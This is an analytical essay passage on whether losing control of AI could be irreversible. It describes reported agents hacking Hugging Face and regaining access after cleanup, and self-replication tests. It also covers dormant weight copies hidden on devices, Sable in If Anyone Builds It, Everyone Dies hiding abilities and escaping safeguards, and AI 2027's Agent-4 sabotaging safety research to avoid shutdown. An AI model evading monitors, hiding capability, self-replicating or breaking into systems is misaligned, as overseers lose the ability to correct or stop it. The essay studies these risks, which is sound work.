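*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher's emergency response proposal, points out that even if containment works and the copies stop running, the danger may return as soon as people switch the networks back on. An AI that expected defeat could leave dormant copies by dividing its weights among many consumer devices, with a program waiting for signs that the emergency was over. Gruetzemacher concedes that a model running this way might be impractically slow, and that the AI would need long-term planning and considerable skill at hacking or persuasion to gain access to so many devices.

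Gruetzemacher also suggests that people could restore the power but leave the networks off indefinitely, including for consumer devices. Or they could replace the network and computing equipment, which he says would give "nearly complete confidence" that the threat had gone. A copy could still survive on something like a drive in somebody's desk, which would be harmless until somebody connected it to a new machine.

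If Gruetzemacher is right, dormant copies make a loss of control enormously expensive to reverse with confidence, though not strictly irreversible. The barrier is prohibitive cost, and he doubts that anyone would pay it unless the damage from the incident had come close to existential. That condition is hard to meet because a dormant AI gives people no new evidence that it exists. He expects the AI to stay hidden and people to be strongly tempted to restore what they had switched off. A government might refuse to replace the equipment even if it could afford to, because the loss would be certain and visible, while some people would say the threat was already over.

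The effort required also depends on the goal. Removing every copy might mean replacing phones and laptops. Preventing copies from growing more powerful might take much less, because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett notes. People could check or rebuild those first and tolerate some surviving copies elsewhere. Barnett also warns that the number of chips outside these centres is rising and that small clusters would be much harder to monitor, so this easier option may not be available for long.

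### What AI agents have managed so far

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on tasks relevant to replication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they performed well at obtaining computing power but less consistently on the other tasks. The report, published in February 2026, judged that current systems could not combine all the necessary abilities over a long period in the real world.

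*The AI Risk Spectrum* gave a similar assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes, while the survey put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take several weeks. The survey also reported that models could not reliably set up working copies of themselves.

That last finding is now out of date. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported tests in which AI agents broke into other computers and started copies of themselves there. It warns that once an agent starts replicating outside the infrastructure it began on, "there is no single off switch". It also notes that a person might release a self-replicating agent on purpose, or an agent might begin replicating on its own initiative, though the second route faces additional barriers. The paper cites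 METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes would become two 40-hour working weeks after about five doublings, in spring 2027. This is a rough guide, because the two-week threshold is itself an estimate and succeeding half the time might not be enough to keep a population of copies running.

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone having told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately disabled, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents left one another messages on a server that supplied them with software, shared what they discovered, and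 found a way online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected passwords and private data.

The agents were looking for answers to the test, a goal that did not require them to survive or multiply. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

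The thefts that OpenAI describes in its account of the break-in are of other people's credentials, data and code, and do not include a copy of the model. The agents seem to have worked from OpenAI's own computers, sending instructions to small programs that they had planted at Hugging Face. If so, they could act on other people's machines, but the model directing them stayed on OpenAI's, and OpenAI could stop them by shutting down work in its own systems. In METR's story, a copy of the model's weights is already elsewhere, so the developer cannot end the incident this way.

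Containing the agents still took a while. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on July 19, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. Staff stopped the tests and, early on July 20, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. They wiped the compromised machines that they knew of and began to rebuild an entire cluster, including its database and storage. By July 23 they had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, and had restricted access to the weights. On July 29 they found another version from the same family still in use. They moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. Wider pauses in training followed.

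OpenAI took ten days from the alert to find the last running version it reported, even though it owned the machines, had the authority to switch them off and wanted to find every copy. A search of other people's machines in many countries would have none of these advantages, and the copies might be hiding.

The incident also included a modest version of the relapse that Gruetzemacher fears. OpenAI took the message server offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. By July 8 the agents had found a new way to leave messages and to reach the internet. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model came across material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. None of this required a plan to survive, because the earlier agents had left useful things behind and the later ones had similar tasks and a reason to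 look for them.

These events weaken the February judgment that current systems could not combine such abilities in the real world. Over several days, the agents found security flaws, used stolen credentials, divided up work and kept going after setbacks. But they did not have to pay for their own computing power or keep a model running on machines whose owners wanted it gone. In METR's scenario, those two abilities determine whether copies can multiply faster than people remove them, and the incident provides almost no evidence about either.

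Outside checks on the recovery are also limited. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the whole clean-up and July 19, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

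## Infrastructure destroyed by rogue AI agents

Computers control power stations, waterworks, factories and vehicles. AI agents that had spread across the internet might gain access to those computers and use them to shut down or wreck the equipment. This kind of takeover becomes irreversible when the damage exceeds what people can repair.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that simulated an attack on infrastructure by rogue AI agents. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

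### The attack and the players' choices

In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks in other countries. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set one week later, players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

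Before the attack was attributed, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched it, they would consider it an act of war and want to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

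After the attribution, players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and wished the United States already had a private channel to the Chinese government for such emergencies. Many players said the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

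The choice between mobilising against China and asking it for close cooperation looks the hardest to reverse, though Smith and colleagues don't rank the choices this way. Players thought it would be very difficult to do both at once, and they had to advise the president a week before they learned who the attacker was. A group that wrongly mobilised against China would have had to call off its military mobilisation and win back China's trust within days.

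Players also disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that the agents might use. Some favoured it as civil defence, while others objected that people might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. People can restart infrastructure that they shut down rather than destroy, but the players worried about shutdowns too, because they expected serious side effects that they couldn't estimate.

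The exercise is better evidence about what officials would want in such a crisis than about whether people could recover from it. Each game ended after the second turn, so nobody played out the recovery. The pessimism about responding also comes largely from the scenario's premise that the agents are already everywhere.

The scenario also doesn't specify how much equipment the attack wrecked. In the second turn, players thought the agents might have compromised infrastructure so heavily that it "could not be easily recovered", and they wanted to be able to reset it to backups. A clean copy of the software would be enough if the agents had only corrupted the controls, but a burned-out transformer would have to be physically replaced.

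### Restarting equipment and replacing it

People can restart a disabled system once they have removed the intruder or found a way around it. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, reports that Ukraine's grid operators went back to manual control when Russian attacks disrupted the grid's digital parts. More modern grids are less likely to allow manual control. Restarting a grid after a complete blackout also requires working communications between sites and some power stations that can start without outside electricity. Engineers can do this work without anything new being manufactured, although people may die while they do it.

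Large power transformers are a particular worry if an attack destroys equipment, because they are hard to replace quickly. They raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again near customers. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait for a transformer at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. ColoradoBiz reported that the wait for generator step-up transformers, which connect power stations to the grid, had passed 160 weeks, or just over three years, by the first quarter of 2026. In May 2026, pv magazine USA reported that PwC analysts put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

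These figures run from order to delivery, so they include time spent waiting in a queue. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), a study of farming after a global loss of infrastructure, puts production itself at 12 to 24 months. In an emergency, governments could move wrecked substations to the front of the queue, ahead of the data centres now competing for the same factory slots.

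That would help much less if the attack destroyed transformers everywhere, because every customer would then have an urgent order. Factories also have little spare capacity. Power Magazine cites an estimate that the US supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025. If an attack destroyed as many transformers as the world's factories make in five years, the last customer would wait at least five years, even if the factories were undamaged and made only replacements.

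It is uncertain whether AI agents could do that much damage through computers alone. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists expected. He thinks AI could change this, mainly by relieving the shortage of human experts. The agents in RAND's scenario also have drones and robots, so they could wreck a substation physically instead of through software.

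### The repair of Ukraine's grid

Ukraine has kept a badly damaged grid running without waiting years for new transformers. In autumn 2025, Russian strikes damaged 8 gigawatts of its generating capacity. By December, crews had restored about half of that, although the strikes were knocking out an average of 60 transformers a month. Artem Nekrasov, the acting energy minister, gave these figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *As of Dec, energy companies restore half of 8 GW of generation* and estimated that restoring the power system would take two months if the strikes stopped.

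The minister had reasons to sound confident during a war, and he presumably meant restoring electricity to customers, a smaller task than replacing everything the country had lost. The World Bank puts the long-term cost of rebuilding Ukraine's energy sector at about $91 billion, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii*.

Ukraine's power grid has held up well despite Russian attacks. UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* summarises a report by Green Deal Ukraine, which counts 5,796 strikes up to February 2026. At the worst point of that winter, conventional power stations could supply only 10.5 to 12 gigawatts, while peak demand was about 18. The report credits the grid's survival to physical protection, fast repairs, spare equipment and the grid's workers, although critical facilities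 lacked 25–30% of the staff they needed.

Ukraine also had help from countries that Russia was not bombing. By March 2026 its partners had sent 114 shipments of equipment weighing more than 1,700 tonnes, according to 24tv.ua's *Россия повредила более 9 гигаватт мощностей*. Over the winter Ukraine raised its electricity import capacity from 1.7 to 2.45 gigawatts, and European partners promised it parts from their closed power plants. If rogue AI agents attacked every country at once, there might be no undamaged neighbour to send spare parts.

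### When damage becomes permanent

Most damage to infrastructure is temporary as long as people can still rebuild. It becomes permanent only if there is no longer enough of what rebuilding requires, such as skilled people, food, spare parts and working factories.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the equipment left after an attack wears out each year. If the remaining factories can add 8% a year, the stock grows by 3% annually and doubles in about 23 years. If they can add only 3%, it shrinks by 2% annually and halves in about 34 years. The attack may have destroyed the same amount in both cases, but the stock grows only if people can make equipment faster than it wears out.

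Severe damage can push a society from the first case into the second because the means of rebuilding depend on one another. Transformer factories need electricity, and engineers can't make repairs while they are looking for food. Output can therefore fall by more than the share of factories destroyed. Jehn and colleagues cite Japan in the Second World War, where production fell by about 80%, more than the share of industrial capacity lost in the war. Japan rebuilt, so even this loss did not put it below the threshold, though peace and foreign help made rebuilding easier.

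The threshold can also move, because people can retrain, repair old machines and make do with simpler ones. A society that is declining five years after an attack may therefore start growing again later. Anyone who claims the damage is permanent has to explain why survivors would not adapt before running out of something they needed.

### Food after a global loss of industry

Famine could deprive a society of the people it needs to rebuild. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how far harvests would fall if a catastrophe disrupted electricity worldwide, and listed coordinated cyberattacks among the possible causes. They fitted a statistical model to the yields of four crops that provide 57% of the calories people eat, then used it to predict yields without the irrigation, fertiliser, pesticides and machinery that depend on industry.

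In the first year, farmers still have enough diesel for their machines but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. From the second year they have no diesel, artificial fertiliser or pesticides, and plough with cattle. The predicted reductions in yield are:

| Crop | First year | After stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
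| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

If half the harvest were lost, the food supply could fall by less than half, because people could eat much of the corn and soybeans that now feed animals. In the model, they do this and slaughter most of their livestock. But the world's food reserves usually last only four to seven months, which leaves little time to reorganise.

The true losses would probably be larger, as *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* acknowledges. The model leaves out seed supply and whether farmers who have always used tractors know how to work without them. It also assumes that some transport still runs and that people can produce and distribute hand tools. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, put the reduction at 60%. Even if there were enough food, people could go hungry if frightened governments banned exports.

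The harm from a blackout depends heavily on how long it lasts. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix et al., 2024) models five kinds of infrastructure, using Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. The model predicts that a cyberattack on the US grid would seriously disrupt the food supply, but that sharing food fairly might prevent famine. If recovery took a year, as it might after an electromagnetic pulse, widespread famine could follow. Rogue agents could therefore do almost as much harm by disabling equipment as by destroying it, if they stopped people from restarting it for long enough.

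These studies don't show that a global loss of industry would by itself leave too few people to rebuild. Half of today's harvest would feed billions if it reached them. But the survivors might be in the wrong places for rebuilding. Yields in Africa fall by only about 26% in the model, because many of its farmers use little fertiliser or machinery, while parts of central Europe lose up to 75%. So hunger would probably be worst in some of the industrial regions whose engineers and factories would be most useful for rebuilding.

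### Whether societies recover from collapse

Luisa Rodriguez has written about both main questions in research on recovery, which are whether a collapse would kill everyone within a few decades and whether survivors would ever regain modern technology. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, she considers a catastrophe that kills half of humanity but does little damage to infrastructure or the climate. She thinks this would be exceedingly unlikely to cause extinction within about a generation. Food, water and power systems might collapse, but she expects several billion people to survive on existing goods.

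That case is almost the reverse of RAND's, in which the attack kills few people but damages the machines. Rodriguez's survivors would inherit more equipment than they could use, while RAND's would have more skilled people for each working machine but fewer goods to live on while they rebuilt. Rodriguez's optimism therefore only partly applies to RAND's case.

On the second question, Rodriguez explores whether a collapse might lead to indefinite technological stagnation, and eventually to extinction, even if many people survived the first decades. This is closer to what an infrastructure scenario would need to be irreversible. It is also harder to study, because no global industrial society has ever collapsed, and the societies that did collapse were smaller and had far less technology to regain.

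Researchers also disagree about how bad the initial losses could be. In a discussion of *Update on civilizational collapse research*, one participant argued that a pandemic would struggle to kill 90% of people and that most nuclear winters would cut the food supply by less than 90%. Another could imagine engineered pandemics or extreme nuclear winters that would kill that many, but thought none of these very likely. Participants also raised the possibility that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that don't depend on the number of deaths. A loss of infrastructure would test this kind of fragility, and the two participants' arguments about death rates are of little use in predicting the result.

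The evidence on which places would recover best is also mixed. Jehn and colleagues found that a society copes better with lost infrastructure if it relies little on digital technology or has a large industrial base, but few places have both. They consider Australia and New Zealand the best placed, provided they can keep trading, with Switzerland and Uruguay as other candidates. A global loss would be permanent only if no such place could recover and help the others. A solar storm seems unlikely to cause that, since it does no further damage once it has passed. Rogue AI agents, however, could target the places that were recovering.

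### What the scenario needs besides destruction

Destroying infrastructure would not be enough by itself to end human control permanently. An AI that destroyed the world's power supply would also cut off the electricity it runs on. People governed themselves for thousands of years without electricity, so a ruined society could still control its own future, however poor it was.

Too few people might survive to rebuild, which would make the barrier physical. The food studies don't establish this outcome, so the scenario would need some other cause that killed far more people than the failure of industrial farming. It would then be much closer to an extinction scenario, and the destroyed power stations would matter less than that cause.

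An opponent could also keep destroying what people rebuild. Kyiv repaired its power plants after the winter of 2025–26, but by October 2026 its mayor was saying that the city's capacity to generate electricity had been "destroyed". According to Mediafax, Olena Pavlenko, who heads a Ukrainian energy think tank, told the news agency AFP that another attack would undo any new repairs. The energy company DTEK has had to repair some facilities dozens of times, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record*. Nekrasov's estimate of two months also depended on the strikes stopping.

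This second possibility is a blocked reversal, and Ukraine's experience suggests that the attacker would need to be very strong. Russia, with a large army and a national economy, had not stopped Ukraine's grid from working after nearly 5,800 strikes. A rogue AI might succeed if it could also attack the countries that would otherwise send spare parts.

A rogue AI would have to do this while keeping its own electricity, computers and weapons working, and while people tried to cut off its supplies. Vermeer's assumption that a rogue AI could survive without human maintainers would therefore have to hold during a war. The factories that the agents take over in the second turn of RAND's game might eventually make them self-sufficient, but the game ends before the factories have to produce any spare parts.

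## Human extinction in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Survivors might rebuild after rogue AI agents wrecked the world's infrastructure, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a takeover that leaves no survivors. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI argues that nobody should build AI more capable than humans. In three chapters, an AI called Sable escapes notice, gains resources, makes people depend on its help and eventually no longer needs them.

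Extinction, the last step, is physically irreversible. But Yudkowsky and Soares think people lose much earlier, while almost everyone is still alive. If so, the reason for calling that loss final must come from the earlier steps.

### How Sable wins

In the book's scenario, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on mathematics problems for sixteen hours using 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI. Sable reasons mainly in long lists of numbers instead of words, and it produces over a trillion of these lists. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide by AI in Context, which made a video version, quotes the book's estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think that many words.

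Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. It solves a few other problems in a way that influences its own later training. Galvanic's safeguards against escape worked on earlier models, but Sable's thinking has changed so much that it doesn't trigger them.

At this point Galvanic could undo everything by switching off its own computers, and the main consequence would be a delayed product. It does nothing because it doesn't know that anything is wrong. This deception is close to a blocked reversal, but Sable has only kept people from trying to stop it, not defeated an attempt. A single engineer who suspected what Sable was doing could still stop the takeover.

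Hidden copies of Sable then run outside Galvanic's control. When Galvanic distils Sable by training a smaller model to imitate it, the copies break in and replace the finished model's weights with ones that Sable prefers. Recovery is now harder, but still possible. Galvanic could withdraw the smaller model and governments could hunt for the copies, with most of the world's computers, money and police on their side, but they would first have to know what Sable had done.

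Next, Sable builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. It causes a global pandemic in several waves, and people come to need AI's help. The deaths are physically irreversible. Even a government that discovered the truth would have to overcome Sable's opposition, and switching off the systems that people now rely on would cause more deaths than it could accept.

In the last chapter, Sable has become a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at every kind of thinking. It builds microscopic machines and no longer needs human workers, and everyone dies. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this ending their "actual best guess" given what is physically possible.

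Suppose Sable had stopped just before the end and kept ten million people alive on a reserve, well fed and healthy. They would still be unable to govern the world as long as Sable could defeat anything they tried. Extinction therefore doesn't explain why people lost, though it makes the outcome far worse and removes the small chance that Sable might one day break down and leave people in charge again.

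The story would also work without the pandemic. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose to write an "especially slow and comprehensible" version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the start of the first of its three chapters to the events of the last.

The book's conclusion depends on Sable becoming much more capable than everyone who might stop it. A reader who finds the pandemic far-fetched hasn't refuted the book, and even being convinced by every step of the middle chapter teaches a reader little about whether the conclusion is true.

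### Why every countermove would fail

In *Can we just pull the plug?*, another of the book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI smarter than people would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it was too late to respond. By the time its operators noticed an escape, it might have found refuge in a rogue state's data centre or be running smaller, more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers. It would also know its own weak points better than people did and plan around them, so it would already have anticipated an attempt to cut its power.

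People could expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would win, just as a weak chess player can be sure of losing to the best chess program without foreseeing any of its moves. This is the strongest reason for treating the loss as final before anyone dies, because it also applies to countermeasures that nobody has invented yet. Vermeer's RAND study of three last resorts against a dispersed AI, by contrast, leaves open the possibility that a fourth would work.

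This is a blocked reversal, and the argument for it depends on how large the gap in capability is and whether anything could make up for it. If the chess program had to start with only its king, the weak player would probably win. At the start of a conflict with AI, humans would have nearly all the factories, money and armies, and they might add to that advantage by limiting in advance what an AI can reach.

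Yudkowsky and Soares have to claim that superior thinking would overcome this handicap and keep overcoming it whatever people tried. Nobody can test the claim directly, because no such AI exists. Wars between human states are poor evidence, because both sides think about equally well.

The resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argue that the handicap would shrink quickly, because a more intelligent AI would learn more from each experiment and run more experiments at once. They also argue that the hard part is getting computers to solve a problem at all, and that they soon learn to solve it quickly and in large volume. This fits tasks that consist mostly of computing, but it less clearly fits building factories, where an AI would still have to wait for concrete to set.

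Other parts of their case concern what people will choose to do. Their short answer to whether developers could keep an AI in a box is "They won't." *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue, and that they have explained away incidents in which models planned to steal their own weights. Events can test these claims about political refusal much sooner. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did stop the models involved and pause some training. But it acted after the break-in, and a more capable AI might have used the delay to move somewhere OpenAI couldn't reach.

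### How quickly the gap opens

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare AI's capabilities with people's ability to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. G is the gap between the two at time *t*. If capability grows faster than control, G rises, but control hasn't necessarily failed, because there may still be a margin of safety. Neither quantity has an agreed unit of measurement, so the formula helps organise the question but can't give a date.

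To illustrate the dispute with invented numbers, suppose capability starts at 40 and grows by 40 a year, while control starts at 100 and grows by 10. G, which is capability minus control, is then −60 at the start, −30 after one year, 0 after two and 30 after three. If capability grew by only 20 a year, G would take six years to reach zero, and people would have four more years to improve their methods of control.

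In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier argues that the book's conclusions require a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from AI less capable than humans to AI far beyond them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Collier replies that if progress is continuous, people can learn from weaker systems and correct their mistakes before they face a stronger one. She complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it.

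She also thinks AI's progress so far counts against a sudden jump. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has since spent years there. Collier is worried about superintelligent AI, and she agrees that safety techniques that worked on a small model from 2023 may not work on more capable and autonomous successors. But she objects to the claim that doom is certain, and to the view that work on present systems can teach nothing useful about later ones.

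Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* shows how that could be so. Yudkowsky and Soares say there that they could have told a story in which everyone is more careful and a much smarter AI escapes much later. They argue that if Galvanic had kept control for longer, "it wouldn't matter in the long run", because somebody would eventually make a mistake unless humanity stopped building such systems.

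*Contra Collier on IABIED*, another defender's reply to Collier's review of the book, points out that "It" in the title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, not weaker systems that people manage to correct. In the discussion that followed, Collier appears to have seen the disagreement as being about whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance.

Gradual progress gives people more attempts before the dangerous system exists, but no second attempt afterwards if that system can defeat everyone. The speed of progress therefore affects how likely people are to lose control, though Yudkowsky is right that it has little effect on whether they could regain it. But his certainty that they will lose control depends on the further assumption that they would waste any extra time they had.

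Sable's unsolved mathematics problem also complicates Collier's position. Gradual progress helps people only if they can see it, and Galvanic underestimates Sable. If an AI underperformed on purpose and then stopped, smooth progress could look like a sudden jump.

### The people AI still needs

An AI that people can't defeat would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which currently depend on human work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Lee debate when that might change. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could keep growing its own population if every human died. It would have to run the power stations, repair whatever broke, mine the quartz and turn it into chips. She thinks AI would need this ability to cause complete human extinction. The research group AI Impacts similarly argues that an AI that killed everyone before it could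 run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. That number is still growing. Fore (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, expects building chip plants and AI data centres to create hundreds of thousands of jobs. Huang has an interest in presenting AI as good for workers, but more AI does currently mean more work for electricians and builders.

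Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Their main disagreement is about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and Cotra suspects that software limits these robots more than hardware does. If annual production started at 10,000 and doubled every year, it would pass ten million after ten years. Lee doubts that such a trend has begun, because the robots' hands are clumsy and their parts wear out. Ten million robots that each broke down once a week would need about 1.4 million repairs a day. He expects companies to buy cheaper, specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job and to hire a person for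 the rest.

Lee also thinks AI may lack knowledge that nobody has written down. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that the chip shortage gives companies good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment. She adds that a superintelligence might bypass robots by developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks developing them could take decades.

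As long as AI depends on tens of millions of people, they could in principle defeat it by refusing to work. But they would have to know that they were working for it and act together. An electrician who repairs a substation may not know whose computers it supplies. An AI that controlled companies could pay its workers like any other employer. If it depended on people who knew what it was, it could threaten them or offer them something they wanted.

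Dependence on human labour thus gives an AI a reason to keep people alive, but it is a much weaker guarantee that people could regain control. It doesn't even protect everyone from death. Forty million workers would be half a percent of the world's population, although they would need farmers, doctors and others to support them. Cotra notes that the danger grows as the number of people an AI needs falls. Once it needs only a few thousand, or a few hundred, coerced workers or willing defectors would be enough.

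In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would only slow a superintelligence down, even at building a power plant. That may be true of an AI with capable machines of its own, but the argument has little bearing on the period before it has them. In their own story, the AI Sable spends that period making itself useful to people, and kills everyone only after it can manage without them.

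### What killing everyone would require

Even a self-sufficient AI would have to find a way to kill people on every continent, who would try to hide. Vermeer also led a RAND study of this problem, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. It could still cause great devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

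A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves before it arrived. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to finish the job:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
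- the ability to survive without human support, because it would have to go on killing after society had collapsed.

He thinks an AI that lacked any of the four would fail, but that people could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

By the end of the book, Sable meets the last three conditions. It doesn't need the first, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to kill people while using the planet for something else. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor intent to harm. People have driven other species to extinction by turning forests into farmland, without wanting them to die out.

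RAND's condition makes more sense for the three methods it studied, since each would probably leave survivors whom only a determined killer would pursue. An AI that took over all the land and resources would leave people nowhere to hide. But the book's version of this relies on machines that nobody has built, so it is much harder to assess than a war or an epidemic.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. A commenter there argues that an AI which had taken control would be in no hurry, because it would probably keep control and could have billions of years to carry out its plans. If so, the difficulty of killing everyone affects how long people survive after losing control but has little effect on whether they regain it.

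Sienicki and Sienicki say that extinction needs its own argument. They trace one possible sequence, in which AI causes harm in the real world, the harm spreads widely, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left fail. Each step needs separate evidence. They allow that the steps may overlap or that the sequence may begin at a later stage. The order is unusual in Sable's story, where people lose their chance to intervene before they have seen any harm.

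Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, in which people might stay alive and even prosper, like the ten million on Sable's reserve. The claim that every countermove fails, if true, is enough to establish permanent disempowerment. To establish extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares also need an AI that can do without human labour and has goals incompatible with human survival.

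## The refusal to shut down in AI 2027

Sable wins in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly because nobody at Galvanic knows anything is wrong. In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues imagine a company whose researchers notice the danger and warn its leaders while they can still switch the AI off. A committee votes on the warning, and the scenario has a separate ending for each result.

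In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the AI and humanity dies. In the "slowdown" ending, it restricts the AI and people survive. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The authors wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They recommend neither ending as a plan. The dates are less certain than the title suggests, since 2027 was the single year they thought most likely and their median forecasts were somewhat later.

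### The evidence before the committee

The company, OpenBrain, leads the world in AI, about two months ahead of DeepCent, a Chinese project. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only in a few areas, so it now wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It secretly plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

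An older model, Agent-3, tests Agent-4 and finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when noise disturbs its network, as though it had been devoting some of its capacity to sabotaging the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover, sometimes when its task gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 until they understand what is happening. In October somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee.

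The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, a difference of two people changing sides. The AI, the chips and the evidence are the same in both. If the slowdown ending is believable, Agent-4's strength can't be the reason it isn't shut down in the race ending, at least in October.

### From the vote to extinction

The table follows the race ending from the vote onwards. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't classify the obstacles, so the last column is an interpretation.

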